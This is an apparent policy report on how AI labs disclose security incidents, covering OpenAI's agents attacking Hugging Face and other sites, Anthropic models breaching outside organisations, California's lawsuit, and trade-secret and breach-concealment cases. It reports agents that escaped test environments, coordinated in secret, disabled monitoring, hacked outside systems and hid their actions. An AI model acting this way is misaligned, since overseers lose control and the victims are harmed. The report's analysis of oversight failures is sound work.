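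The reporting deadlines depend on when a company discovers or suspects an incident, so a lab that monitors its agents poorly gets more time to report.

#### What the outside investigators added

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the attack. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might misbehave, published their own reports the same day. According to Fortune's account of the reports, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

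METR found that the agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. This makes the monitoring failure look worse. Bad luck could explain missing a single agent's escape, but it's hard to explain how a company that was watching closely could miss that much traffic.

METR judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes* (2026), from a small local outlet, describes the motive more simply as cheating on assigned tasks, and adds that the agents then tried to conceal what they had done. The difference matters a little for security, because an agent that wants to know how its score is calculated might have reason to look in many places, including its developer's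 own systems.

The outside reports are the best evidence available on any of these incidents, since the investigators could check OpenAI's account against the agents' messages and reasoning. But they needed OpenAI's cooperation, which no reporting law required. Their findings also cover only one attack, and OpenAI has since told California that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

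### Anthropic's three organisations

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations. It had found the breaches by reviewing records of past test runs. The models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. The faulty tests dated back to April. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 published had run on 15 systems.

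The earliest of these tests took place more than three months before the disclosure. Anthropic had the evidence in its records for most of that time, but either nobody had looked at it or nobody had understood it. This fits the company's admission in its Roadmap that its central monitoring is still incomplete.

Anthropic deserves some credit for finding its incidents through its own search, whereas OpenAI's disclosure came after a victim complained. A lab that never reviews its old test runs will have nothing to disclose. Publishing the results presumably also hurt Anthropic, because people who count known incidents will count these against it. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, which the July review may have missed or which may have happened later.

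It is less clear what Anthropic told the authorities. Both labs had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office by October, but that isn't the same as filing a serious incident report. Rep. Casar's office was asking which government bodies and affected parties Anthropic had told.

Meta has also said that its AI systems hacked into places where they shouldn't have been, according to NPR.

### The wiki, RubyGems and the Australian portal

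Outside researchers documented how OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a disused German-language website, and used it as a discussion forum. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. The damage was slight, but a developer's monitoring should catch activity like hundreds of agents talking to each other on someone else's website.

<br>

Independent researchers said that in May 2026 OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a public registry where programmers download software written in the Ruby language, and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. The researchers published their account on 11 September, about four months later. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

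OpenAI and the researchers agree that the agents used RubyGems but disagree about what the agents were doing there. OpenAI said it could not confirm the researchers' claim, which is weaker than denying it. OpenAI holds the agents' records, so it was much better placed than the researchers to settle the question, and its inability to confirm the claim may mean that those records are incomplete.

In June an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics, according to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) adds that OpenAI's models accessed data that wasn't public. Neither account gives the date when OpenAI noticed the intrusion or told the Australian government. OpenAI says it has notified the organisations affected by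 its agents, but without dates we can't tell whether they heard within days or after months.

The table sets out the sequence for each incident.

| Incident | When it happened | Who brought it to light | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Report to the EU's AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | By 20 July | 16 July (attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Yes; date unclear |
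| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | Anthropic, reviewing old test runs | By 30 July | 30 July | Unclear |
| DseWiki | Unclear | Outside researchers | Unclear | By early September | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems | May | Outside researchers | Unclear | 11 September | None by 18 September |
| Australian health portal | June | Unclear | Unclear | By 16 November | Unclear |

### Why California's law didn't apply

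California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI lost control of its agents, but the law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and this one did not. The damage was also far below the $1 billion that would make it a catastrophe under the law.

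The clause on models that deceive their developers is more open to argument because it doesn't require any injury. The Attorney General himself now alleges that OpenAI's models conceal misbehaviour and try to deceive their monitors. The clause excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking. Officials could still reasonably have decided that the agents had little need to deceive anyone because they mostly went unwatched, or that the attack didn't raise the risk of a catastrophe enough to qualify.

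A later discovery seems closer to what the clause describes. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI may have reported this to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the public wouldn't know because the state keeps these filings confidential.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have accepted his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill had a broader list of incidents, and an attack by hundreds of coordinated agents on another company would have had a good chance of qualifying. OpenAI has asked for amendments to SB 53 (discussed in a later section).

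New York's amended RAISE Act wasn't yet in force, and with the same definition of an incident it would probably have made no difference.

### What the EU received

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, and Bastians and Herbosch concluded that the AI Act required it to. If OpenAI became aware of its agents' involvement on 20 July, it had until 25 July to file an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code of Practice. The period may have started earlier, when Hugging Face first contacted OpenAI, because a reasonable suspicion is enough to start it. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission seems to have published the filing date, so outsiders can't check whether the report was on time.

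A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not submitted a formal report on the RubyGems incident, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Under the narrow reading of the Code, OpenAI probably didn't have to report it, because the agents hadn't caused any of the harms that the Act lists. Under the broad reading, a cyberattack must be reported even if it causes no further harm. If the researchers' account gave OpenAI reason to suspect a cyberattack, the five-day deadline expired on 16 September, two days before Euractiv's article appeared.

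Euractiv inferred that OpenAI was interpreting its duty fairly narrowly by reporting only its worst known incident. It counted the German wiki as another incident that OpenAI had not reported. However, Hennis cited the Commission's confirmation that it had received a report about the wiki. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI filed late. In that case, OpenAI may have begun reporting more readily after the press and the Commission criticised it, but this is a guess because nobody has published the dates.

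The Commission contributed to any change in reporting. In early September it warned AI developers to take incident reporting seriously. On 16 September OpenAI published further cases of "misalignment", its term for models taking actions the company didn't intend, and announced an internal framework meant to speed up reporting. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI chooses which cases it publishes and how much it explains.

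The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said on 9 October that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information to developers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. Constantin (2026) reports this in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* and relays a Euronews report that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it sent them requests because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen didn't name the companies in her speeches, and Constantin's outlet had not verified the Euronews report.

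If the Act's exemption for research covers tests like these, OpenAI's report about Hugging Face was voluntary. The exemption matters more when labs do more of their dangerous work before release, and most of the agents' known intrusions happened before release. The requests for information could help establish where the exemption ends, since a company that thinks the AI Office has no power over its tests will have to either say so or answer.

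### The Attorney General's suit

The office of California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September and served the company with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, at the end of that month (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November.

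The complaint cites two old and general laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance lets the state act against conduct that endangers a whole community. Neither requires the state to show that OpenAI's agents injured anyone. The title page doesn't cite SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law also covers practices that break other laws.

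#### Misleading statements

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring of its models and secure environments for testing them. According to the complaint, OpenAI removes safeguards from its models while it experiments on them, failed to follow its internal policies, and continued despite evidence that its defences could not contain the models.

This is the closest any authority has come to testing a frontier developer's security claims against an actual incident, by comparing what the company said about its precautions with what the attack revealed about them. OpenAI's best defence on this point is probably that its statements described precautions and didn't guarantee that they would work, since agents can escape from a well-built environment. The promise of monitoring is harder to defend this way, because OpenAI has admitted that it lacked some of the monitoring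 its own researchers thought important. A court would still have to decide whether the public statements promised that kind of monitoring.

In 2025 Bonta approved OpenAI's restructuring in exchange for a binding agreement that included security commitments, such as an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. This account comes from Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relies on a Politico report. California should find such an agreement easier to enforce than promises in a blog post, provided the terms are specific enough to establish a violation.

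#### Undisclosed incidents

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR. Focal News reports that OpenAI's public log lists 28 incidents. If all 28 are among the more than 80, the company has published about a third of them.

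Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that the figure is OpenAI's own count of loss-of-control incidents, not of confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that briefly loaded a web page it wasn't supposed to visit might count. OpenAI says it hasn't identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. That could well be true, but outsiders can't currently verify it.

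Some of the other incidents were more than trivial. Besides the Australian portal, the complaint describes attacks on databases of widely used code and on informational websites. According to Focal News, the complaint's unnamed victims include a law enforcement agency, a federal agency, schools and small businesses. Because the complaint doesn't name them, a school that the agents reached wouldn't learn of it from the complaint.

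Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint's demand that "[f]ar more is required". NPR reports that the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

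The state learned more from even this grudging response than from its reporting law, SB 53, which had been in force for ten months by then. The state has never said that it received a report about any of these incidents under that law, but one investigation produced a count of 80. OpenAI supplied that count, so it includes only what OpenAI noticed or later found in its records.

#### OpenAI's answer

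OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He denied that OpenAI had stonewalled and said it had briefed the Attorney General's office several times, according to Myrow. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes, via CNBC, a fuller statement in which OpenAI said that since July it had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying and disclosing misalignment.

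This is a respectable list, and OpenAI has disclosed far more about the Hugging Face incident than it did about the 2023 theft from its staff forum. But most of the list concerns one attack, and the state's complaint is largely about other incidents. A company can disclose a lot about an incident that is already widely known and still say little about the rest.

Pusateri's point about other labs also has some merit. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar problems, and a lab that looks hard for incidents, counts them and admits the count to a regulator shouldn't end up worse off than one that never counted. If other developers conclude from the suit that keeping a count is dangerous, they may keep fewer records. But if every major lab has had incidents like these, several have yet to tell the public.

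#### What the suit could bring out

The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication as a separate violation, which could make the total much larger.

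The more valuable result for outsiders may be information. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, could generate "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". Myrow noted that this would depend on the case not settling before trial. Courts can also seal documents that contain trade secrets, and OpenAI would ask them to seal evidence describing its security defences. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

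Other authorities are collecting evidence. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter that a coalition of 15 states sent the company after the Hugging Face attack. The states said OpenAI's safety failures posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States", and demanded that it preserve its records of the attack. This may prove useful because companies routinely delete old logs, and an agent's activity may be impossible to reconstruct without them. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has opened an investigation of the whole industry, though Myrow warns that such investigations can take years.

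### The bearing on model weights

The introduction to the complaint doesn't include copying weights among the many things it lists that OpenAI's agents did, and press accounts of the suit don't mention it either. OpenAI's public promises about weights concern encryption, access controls and monitoring of the weights themselves, so an escape from a test environment doesn't directly contradict them.

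The closest allegation, made in the complaint, is that swarms of experimental agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. An administrator can usually change settings, read files and create accounts, so a thief trying to reach the weights would want this kind of access. The complaint's introduction doesn't identify the systems. If they were separate from those that store the weights, or if the rule that several people must approve access to the weights also applies to administrators, the agents may have been no nearer to the weights than the hacker who read the staff forum.

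OpenAI seems to have considered the possibility that an agent could reach its model weights. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that in August the company listed "further controlling access to model weights" among its responses to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI didn't say that any agent had reached the weights, but it would have had little reason to include this measure if it thought its existing controls were sufficient against its own agents.

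The agents showed that data could leave an environment OpenAI believed to be sealed. Stealing weights that way would be harder than sending messages, because the files are enormous and a limit on outgoing traffic could stop or reveal the transfer. Anthropic uses such limits in its ASL-3 protections for this reason, but they help only on routes a company knows about.

The way people discovered these incidents is more worrying for weight security than anything the agents did. Hugging Face noticed the attack because it was the victim and its defences alerted it. Researchers could study the wiki and RubyGems incidents because the agents left traces on public websites. A spy who copies a model's weights, as in Case A, leaves traces only inside the developer's systems, where outsiders can't see them. The developer would have to catch him with its own monitoring, and in July OpenAI's monitoring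 missed hundreds of the company's agents for days.

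## What do cases over stolen AI secrets reveal?

Court cases over stolen AI secrets have given the public more detail about a developer's internal security than reporting laws have. The best documented is the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied more than a thousand confidential files over almost a year. Google had recorded his network activity, but it didn't discover most of the copying until 19 months after he began, when it learned that he had been promoting his own company in China. None of the known cases involves model weights. All of them involve insiders, so they don't help much in judging how well a lab would resist a spy breaking in from outside.

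### Why lawsuits bring out security details

A prosecutor who accuses someone of theft has to describe what the defendant took, when and how, and then prove it to a jury, and indictments and trials are usually public. California's incident form requires far less detail, and the fuller reports sent to the EU's AI Office stay confidential.

Trade-secret law also makes the owner's security an issue at trial, which is especially useful to outsiders. Information qualifies as a trade secret only if the owner keeps it secret, protects it reasonably, and gains economic value from the secrecy, as Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) explains. If the owner took no "reasonable measures" to protect the information, nobody can be guilty of stealing a trade secret, however obvious the copying. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that Google had guarded its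 files, and Ding's lawyers had every reason to argue that it hadn't, whereas nobody has the role of disputing a company's security when it fills in an incident form.

The standard is not demanding. JD Supra's *Google Engineer Who Stole AI Trade Secrets Gets Guilty Verdict* describes it as "basic, good-faith measures" and points to the contracts that Google required its employees to sign. A company can meet the standard even if a determined employee can defeat its security, and in theft cases, the question of whether the company met it usually comes up only after somebody has done so.

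### Linwei Ding and Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. His job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software, and the AI models they supported. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The indictment sorts the alleged secrets into seven categories. Three concern TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Two concern its systems built from GPUs, which it buys from another company, and two concern a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines.

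The reported size of the theft varies by source and by what is counted. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Bloomberg Law's report of the opening statements gives 14,000 files, probably a mistake for pages. Prosecutors claimed that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.

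#### The controls, and how he got past them

Google's security controls were extensive on paper. According to the indictment, the company identified every device on its network, required two-factor authentication, and logged transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. A data loss prevention system monitored some of the data entering and leaving the network. Software and human analysts compared where employees scanned their badges with where they logged in, and a mismatch would generate an "Impossible Location Signal". Google also limited network access for employees travelling to China.

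Ding got past the monitoring without hacking. He copied material from Google's files into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded those. *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that a Google security manager testified that the cutting and pasting removed information identifying Google as the author. The monitoring system may have been checking for that information.

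The table follows the indictment's account of what Ding did and what Google knew.

| Date | What Ding did | What Google knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Uploaded more than 1,000 files to his first personal account | Its records showed the uploads, but it didn't discover them until 29 December 2023 |
| June 2022 | Received an offer to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese startup | Nothing; he never told Google about Rongshu |
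| By 30 May 2023 | Founded a second startup, Zhisuan, in China | Nothing until December |
| 24 November 2023 | Pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing | Nothing for five weeks |
| 2 December 2023 | Uploaded more files, to a second account, while in China | Detected this by 8 December and questioned him |
| 4, 6 and 8 December 2023 | Had a colleague scan his badge so that he seemed to be at the office | Found out on 29 December, from camera footage |
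| 26 December 2023 | Resigned, having booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January | Knew about the resignation but not the flight |
| 29 December 2023 | Was still employed, with a week to go | Learned of the Beijing pitch, cut off his access and found the earlier uploads |

Google deserves credit for catching the December upload within six days through its own monitoring. The indictment doesn't explain why the monitoring caught this upload and missed the others. Perhaps Ding had stopped using the copying trick, or the upload stood out because he was in China.

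Google then made its worst mistake, which was not checking Ding's assurances right away. On 8 December, Ding told the investigator that he had only wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had permanently deleted everything. That same day, a colleague was scanning Ding's badge in the United States to hide that he was in China. Google could have searched the history of Ding's uploads that day, but by the indictment's account it did so three weeks later, after it learned about the pitch.

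The delay may have made the loss worse. Prosecutors said Ding downloaded the stolen files from his cloud account to his own laptop that December. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* dates the download to less than two weeks before he left Google, which was after he signed the statement.

Google found the old uploads nine days before Ding's flight, and the FBI searched his home the day before the flight. If he had promoted his company less publicly, he might well have left for China with Google still unaware of most of what he took. The indictment doesn't reveal how Google learned about the pitch, so we can't tell whether its security staff were looking for such activity or somebody tipped them off.

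#### Were Google's measures reasonable?

Ding's lawyers attacked Google's controls at the trial in January 2026. They said that more than 160,000 people could open many of the 105 documents and that some had no confidentiality notices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). They also argued that other documents were wrongly labeled "Confidential," including one with a cartoon. "No one seemed to know what the system was," his attorney Grant Fondo told the jury.

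This is hard to reconcile with the indictment, in which prosecutors said that Google restricted the secrets to a subset of employees whose jobs related to them. Perhaps the two sides were describing different documents. The 160,000 figure comes from a defence lawyer and may be the count least flattering to Google, but he gave it in open court, where prosecutors could challenge it. A company would be unlikely to publish such a number in a safety framework.

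On 29 January the jury found Ding guilty of all seven counts of trade-secret theft and all seven counts of economic espionage, which is theft intended or known to benefit a foreign government. It took three hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The jurors also had to mark which documents they considered stolen trade secrets. In a later filing summarised in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026), the defence said that the jury had not found 97 of 112 alleged secrets proven. (It isn't clear why this total differs from the 105 documents discussed at the trial.)

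If the defence counted correctly, the convictions rest on about 15 items. In convicting, the jury accepted that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect some of its secrets. It may have rejected the others because Google had guarded them badly, because the information was already public in Google's patents, or for some other reason.

The two sides also disagreed about how much the documents would help a rival. Prosecutors said Ding could "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. A defence expert, Steve Novak, testified that some of the information would be valuable to competitors but that nobody could use it to copy Google's data-centre technology, according to Miller (2026).

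#### The sentence and the appeals

Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)). On 20 August he threw out the espionage convictions. Prosecutors had shown that Ding was interested in working with Chinese government bodies in late 2023, but not that he had this in mind when he uploaded the files. Chhabria also noted that the trial had produced no sign that the people Ding worked with in China had government ties, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

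On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. The prison term was above the standard range of zero to six months. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports restitution of more than $189,000 and a fine of $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500.

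The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to KSAT's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, saying that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from the theft. The jury never had to decide whether Zhisuan had done either, and Ding's lawyers had told jurors that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files.

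The theft convictions matter more than the dispute about China for judging Google's security. On the facts that Chhabria accepted, Google lost the files to an engineer who wanted to start a business. A foreign intelligence service could presumably have helped the same engineer avoid detection, for example by advising him not to pitch to investors while Google still employed him.

#### The case and Google's claims

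The case doesn't directly contradict any of the claims about Google's security quoted earlier. Google DeepMind promised "state-of-the-art security mitigations" in a framework published long after the theft, which is about models rather than chip designs. Google also joined the White House commitments of July 2023, but those concerned unreleased model weights, and Ding had finished his main uploads by then.

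Google caught one upload in six days but missed a year of others. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, published after the August ruling, correctly says that Google detected the exfiltration, reported it and testified, but that summary doesn't separate the upload Google caught from the ones it missed.

More importantly, Google's experience suggests that outsiders shouldn't infer much from a company's list of security controls, even an accurate one. The controls listed in the indictment, which include logging, monitoring, authentication and restricted access, resemble those in the frontier developers' frameworks. Every item could have been accurate in May 2022, and an employee could still send confidential files to a personal account for a year. The same caution applies to OpenAI's description of its "continuous monitoring" and detailed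 logging, which may be just as accurate.

The public found out on 6 March 2024, when the Justice Department announced the first charges (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). That was more than 21 months after the first upload and about ten weeks after Google discovered it. The SEC's rule on disclosing material incidents had taken effect in December 2023, the same month Google made the discovery. But Google's parent company, worth about $1.75 trillion, could easily have decided that losing some design documents was not material.

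### xAI's suits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, violating a California law on computer access, and fraud. He allegedly copied confidential files on 25 July, the day he sold about $7 million of xAI stock, and resigned three days later to join OpenAI, according to Particle News' *xAI sues ex-engineer over alleged Grok trade-secret theft linked to OpenAI job*.

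xAI says Li admitted the theft in writing, with his criminal lawyer present, and also admitted trying to cover his tracks (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025)). The admission came on 14 August, by xAI's account, and the company says it later found more material on his devices that he hadn't mentioned. These are xAI's allegations, and a written admission would be strong evidence if it reads as xAI describes it.

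If the dates are right, xAI confronted Li within three weeks of the copying and told the public within five. That is much faster than Google, though a sudden resignation to join a rival is an obvious reason to check someone's recent activity. According to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, Li allegedly uploaded xAI's entire source code base to a personal cloud account. If that's accurate, xAI's controls didn't stop one engineer from taking all of its code at once.

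The court issued a temporary restraining order against Li in September 2025. His lawyer had conceded early in the hearing that the judge would issue one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* treats the order as confirmation that the court thought xAI would probably win on its trade-secret claim, but the concession seems to make it weaker evidence than that. Li was facing a criminal investigation, and his lawyer was worried about self-incrimination. Li therefore had good reason to say as little as possible, which could leave xAI's account of its own security largely unchallenged.

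xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that former xAI employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its chatbot Grok, to their new jobs there. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again on 15 June, this time permanently. She found that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, or that Li disclosed secrets in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*. xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time and to what Lin considered "routine" parts of hiring, such as asking about past projects (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*).

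Lin's ruling was about OpenAI's conduct, so it doesn't clear Li or establish whether xAI guarded its code well. xAI's supporting exhibits included employment agreements, correspondence and the restraining order. Such documents can help show in court that a company took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, but they don't show how a whole code base could leave the company.

Suing also gives a company a reason to keep quiet about its other security lapses. For example, a defendant sued by xAI could cite the secret key that an xAI employee left on GitHub in 2025 to argue that the company was careless with its secrets in general. The court would care most, though, about how xAI protected the files the defendant was accused of taking.

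Federal prosecutors brought another case over Google's technology in 2026, alleging that secrets about chips rather than models had gone to Iran.

### How good is this evidence?

The Ding case produced better evidence than any report or disclosure described so far, except possibly the outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack. Witnesses testified under oath, the defence could cross-examine them, and prosecutors had to prove the theft beyond reasonable doubt. The espionage counts also show why it is worth waiting for a court to test an allegation. The government presented them as central to the case, but they lasted less than seven months after the verdict.

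But the evidence is old by the time of trial. Google's security manager testified more than three and a half years after the first upload, and Google may have fixed the weakness long before then. Investors and regulators can't learn from the trial how well Google guards its models today.

The cases are also an unrepresentative sample of thefts. A theft reaches court only if someone notices it, identifies the thief and finds him within the court's reach, and if the company is willing to discuss its failure in public. A company that wants to avoid embarrassment can instead take back a laptop, collect a signed promise and let the employee go. A foreign intelligence officer who copied files from abroad would probably never stand trial.

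Even a public case can leave out details of a company's security. Judges can seal documents to protect the stolen secrets, and a company has an obvious reason to ask them to seal descriptions of its defences too. A suit can also end before a jury hears anything about security, as xAI's case against OpenAI did.

Finally, much of what these cases show about security controls comes from the owner of the secrets, who needs a jury to believe the controls were reasonable. Google had an interest in presenting Ding's method as clever evasion rather than a gap any employee could have found. Ding's lawyers had the opposite interest, so the trial record is more trustworthy than the indictment. The indictment is in turn more trustworthy than a complaint like xAI's that no opponent has answered in court.

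### Would a theft of weights reach a court?

All the known cases concern chip designs, data-centre software, source code and similar material. These can help a rival train its own model, but unlike stolen weights, they don't let anyone run Gemini or Grok right away.

Ding's method of pasting material into a notes app wouldn't work on a frontier model's weights, because the files are too large. Their size should also make copying them easier to notice than uploading a few PDFs, provided that somebody is watching. But a lab that catches an employee with a few files and accepts his word about the rest, as Ding's employer did for three weeks after 8 December, could make the same mistake with weights.

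If an employee took the weights to a competitor, as in Case B, the public would probably find out through a lawsuit or prosecution, since neither California nor New York requires a report. The company would have a strong commercial reason to sue, and its case might be easier to prove than one about stolen code. Beck Reed Riden point out that without deep access to a rival's systems, it may be impossible to show that stolen source code contributed to the rival's model. Stolen weights are easier to recognise if the rival sells access to the model, because the model's answers can reveal its origin, as they did when Mistral's "miqu" leaked. A rival that studied the weights privately and used them only to improve its own model would be much harder to catch.

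## What happens to companies that conceal breaches?

A company that says nothing about a breach often breaks no law, but one that lies about it can face fines, lawsuits and criminal charges. In the leading American cases, companies paid regulators and state governments between about $1 million and $148 million, and a jury convicted one security chief of two felonies. None of those cases involved AI models. If a frontier developer's model weights are stolen but haven't hurt anyone, the developer doesn't have to report the theft to California or New York, so its main legal risk comes from what it says about its security afterwards.

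### When silence becomes concealment

A company can lawfully stay silent about a breach if no rule requires it to disclose the breach and its silence doesn't make its other statements misleading. OpenAI probably met both conditions when it stayed silent about the 2023 intrusion into its staff forum.

In the most serious cases, concealing a breach can be a federal crime. Misprision of a felony means knowing that somebody has committed a felony, actively concealing it and not reporting it to the authorities. It carries up to three years in prison. Hacking into a developer's servers to copy its model weights would almost certainly be a felony. Merely keeping quiet about the theft would not be misprision, but a manager who paid the thief to sign a false account of what he took could be guilty of it, even though SB 53 required no report.

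Obstruction of a federal proceeding carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors must show that a federal agency had a proceeding under way, that the defendant knew about it, and that he corruptly tried to impede it.

### Uber and its security chief

Joe Sullivan's case involved both crimes. In 2014 a hacker found a key to Uber's data storage in code posted publicly on GitHub and downloaded records about tens of thousands of drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated and asked about any other unauthorized access to users' personal information, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*.

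Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in 2015 and testified to the FTC about the company's security on 4 November 2016. Ten days later, hackers emailed him to say Uber had been breached again. They had found similar keys in its private GitHub account and taken data on about 57 million users, along with 600,000 driver's licence numbers.

Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out". Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin, supposedly under its bug bounty programme, which rewards researchers for reporting security flaws. The hackers signed non-disclosure agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. According to Judge McKeown's appeals court opinion in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), Sullivan also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, though the hackers had just taken unencrypted files.

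The breach stayed secret for a year. Uber hired a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, in 2017, and Sullivan misled him about it too. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and told the public that November.

A jury convicted Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstruction and misprision (concealing a felony) in October 2022 for hiding a breach. Prosecutors wanted 15 months in prison, but the judge gave him three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine because the case was the first of its kind. The judge said later offenders would go to prison (Daily Journal's *Uber security chief gets probation, fine for hiding breach*, 2023). The appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused a rehearing that November. The Supreme Court then declined to take the case (MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction*,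 29 June 2026).

On appeal, Sullivan argued that the non-disclosure agreement had authorised the hack after the fact. The court answered that a hacker needs permission at the moment of access. A developer likewise couldn't turn a theft of weights into authorised research by paying the thief afterwards.

Sullivan also argued that withholding information is obstruction only if the defendant had a duty to disclose it. The court didn't decide this, because Uber admittedly had such a duty and the jury must have found that Sullivan caused the company to break it. So it remains unclear, at least in that court, whether an executive can obstruct an investigation just by keeping quiet about something nobody had to disclose.

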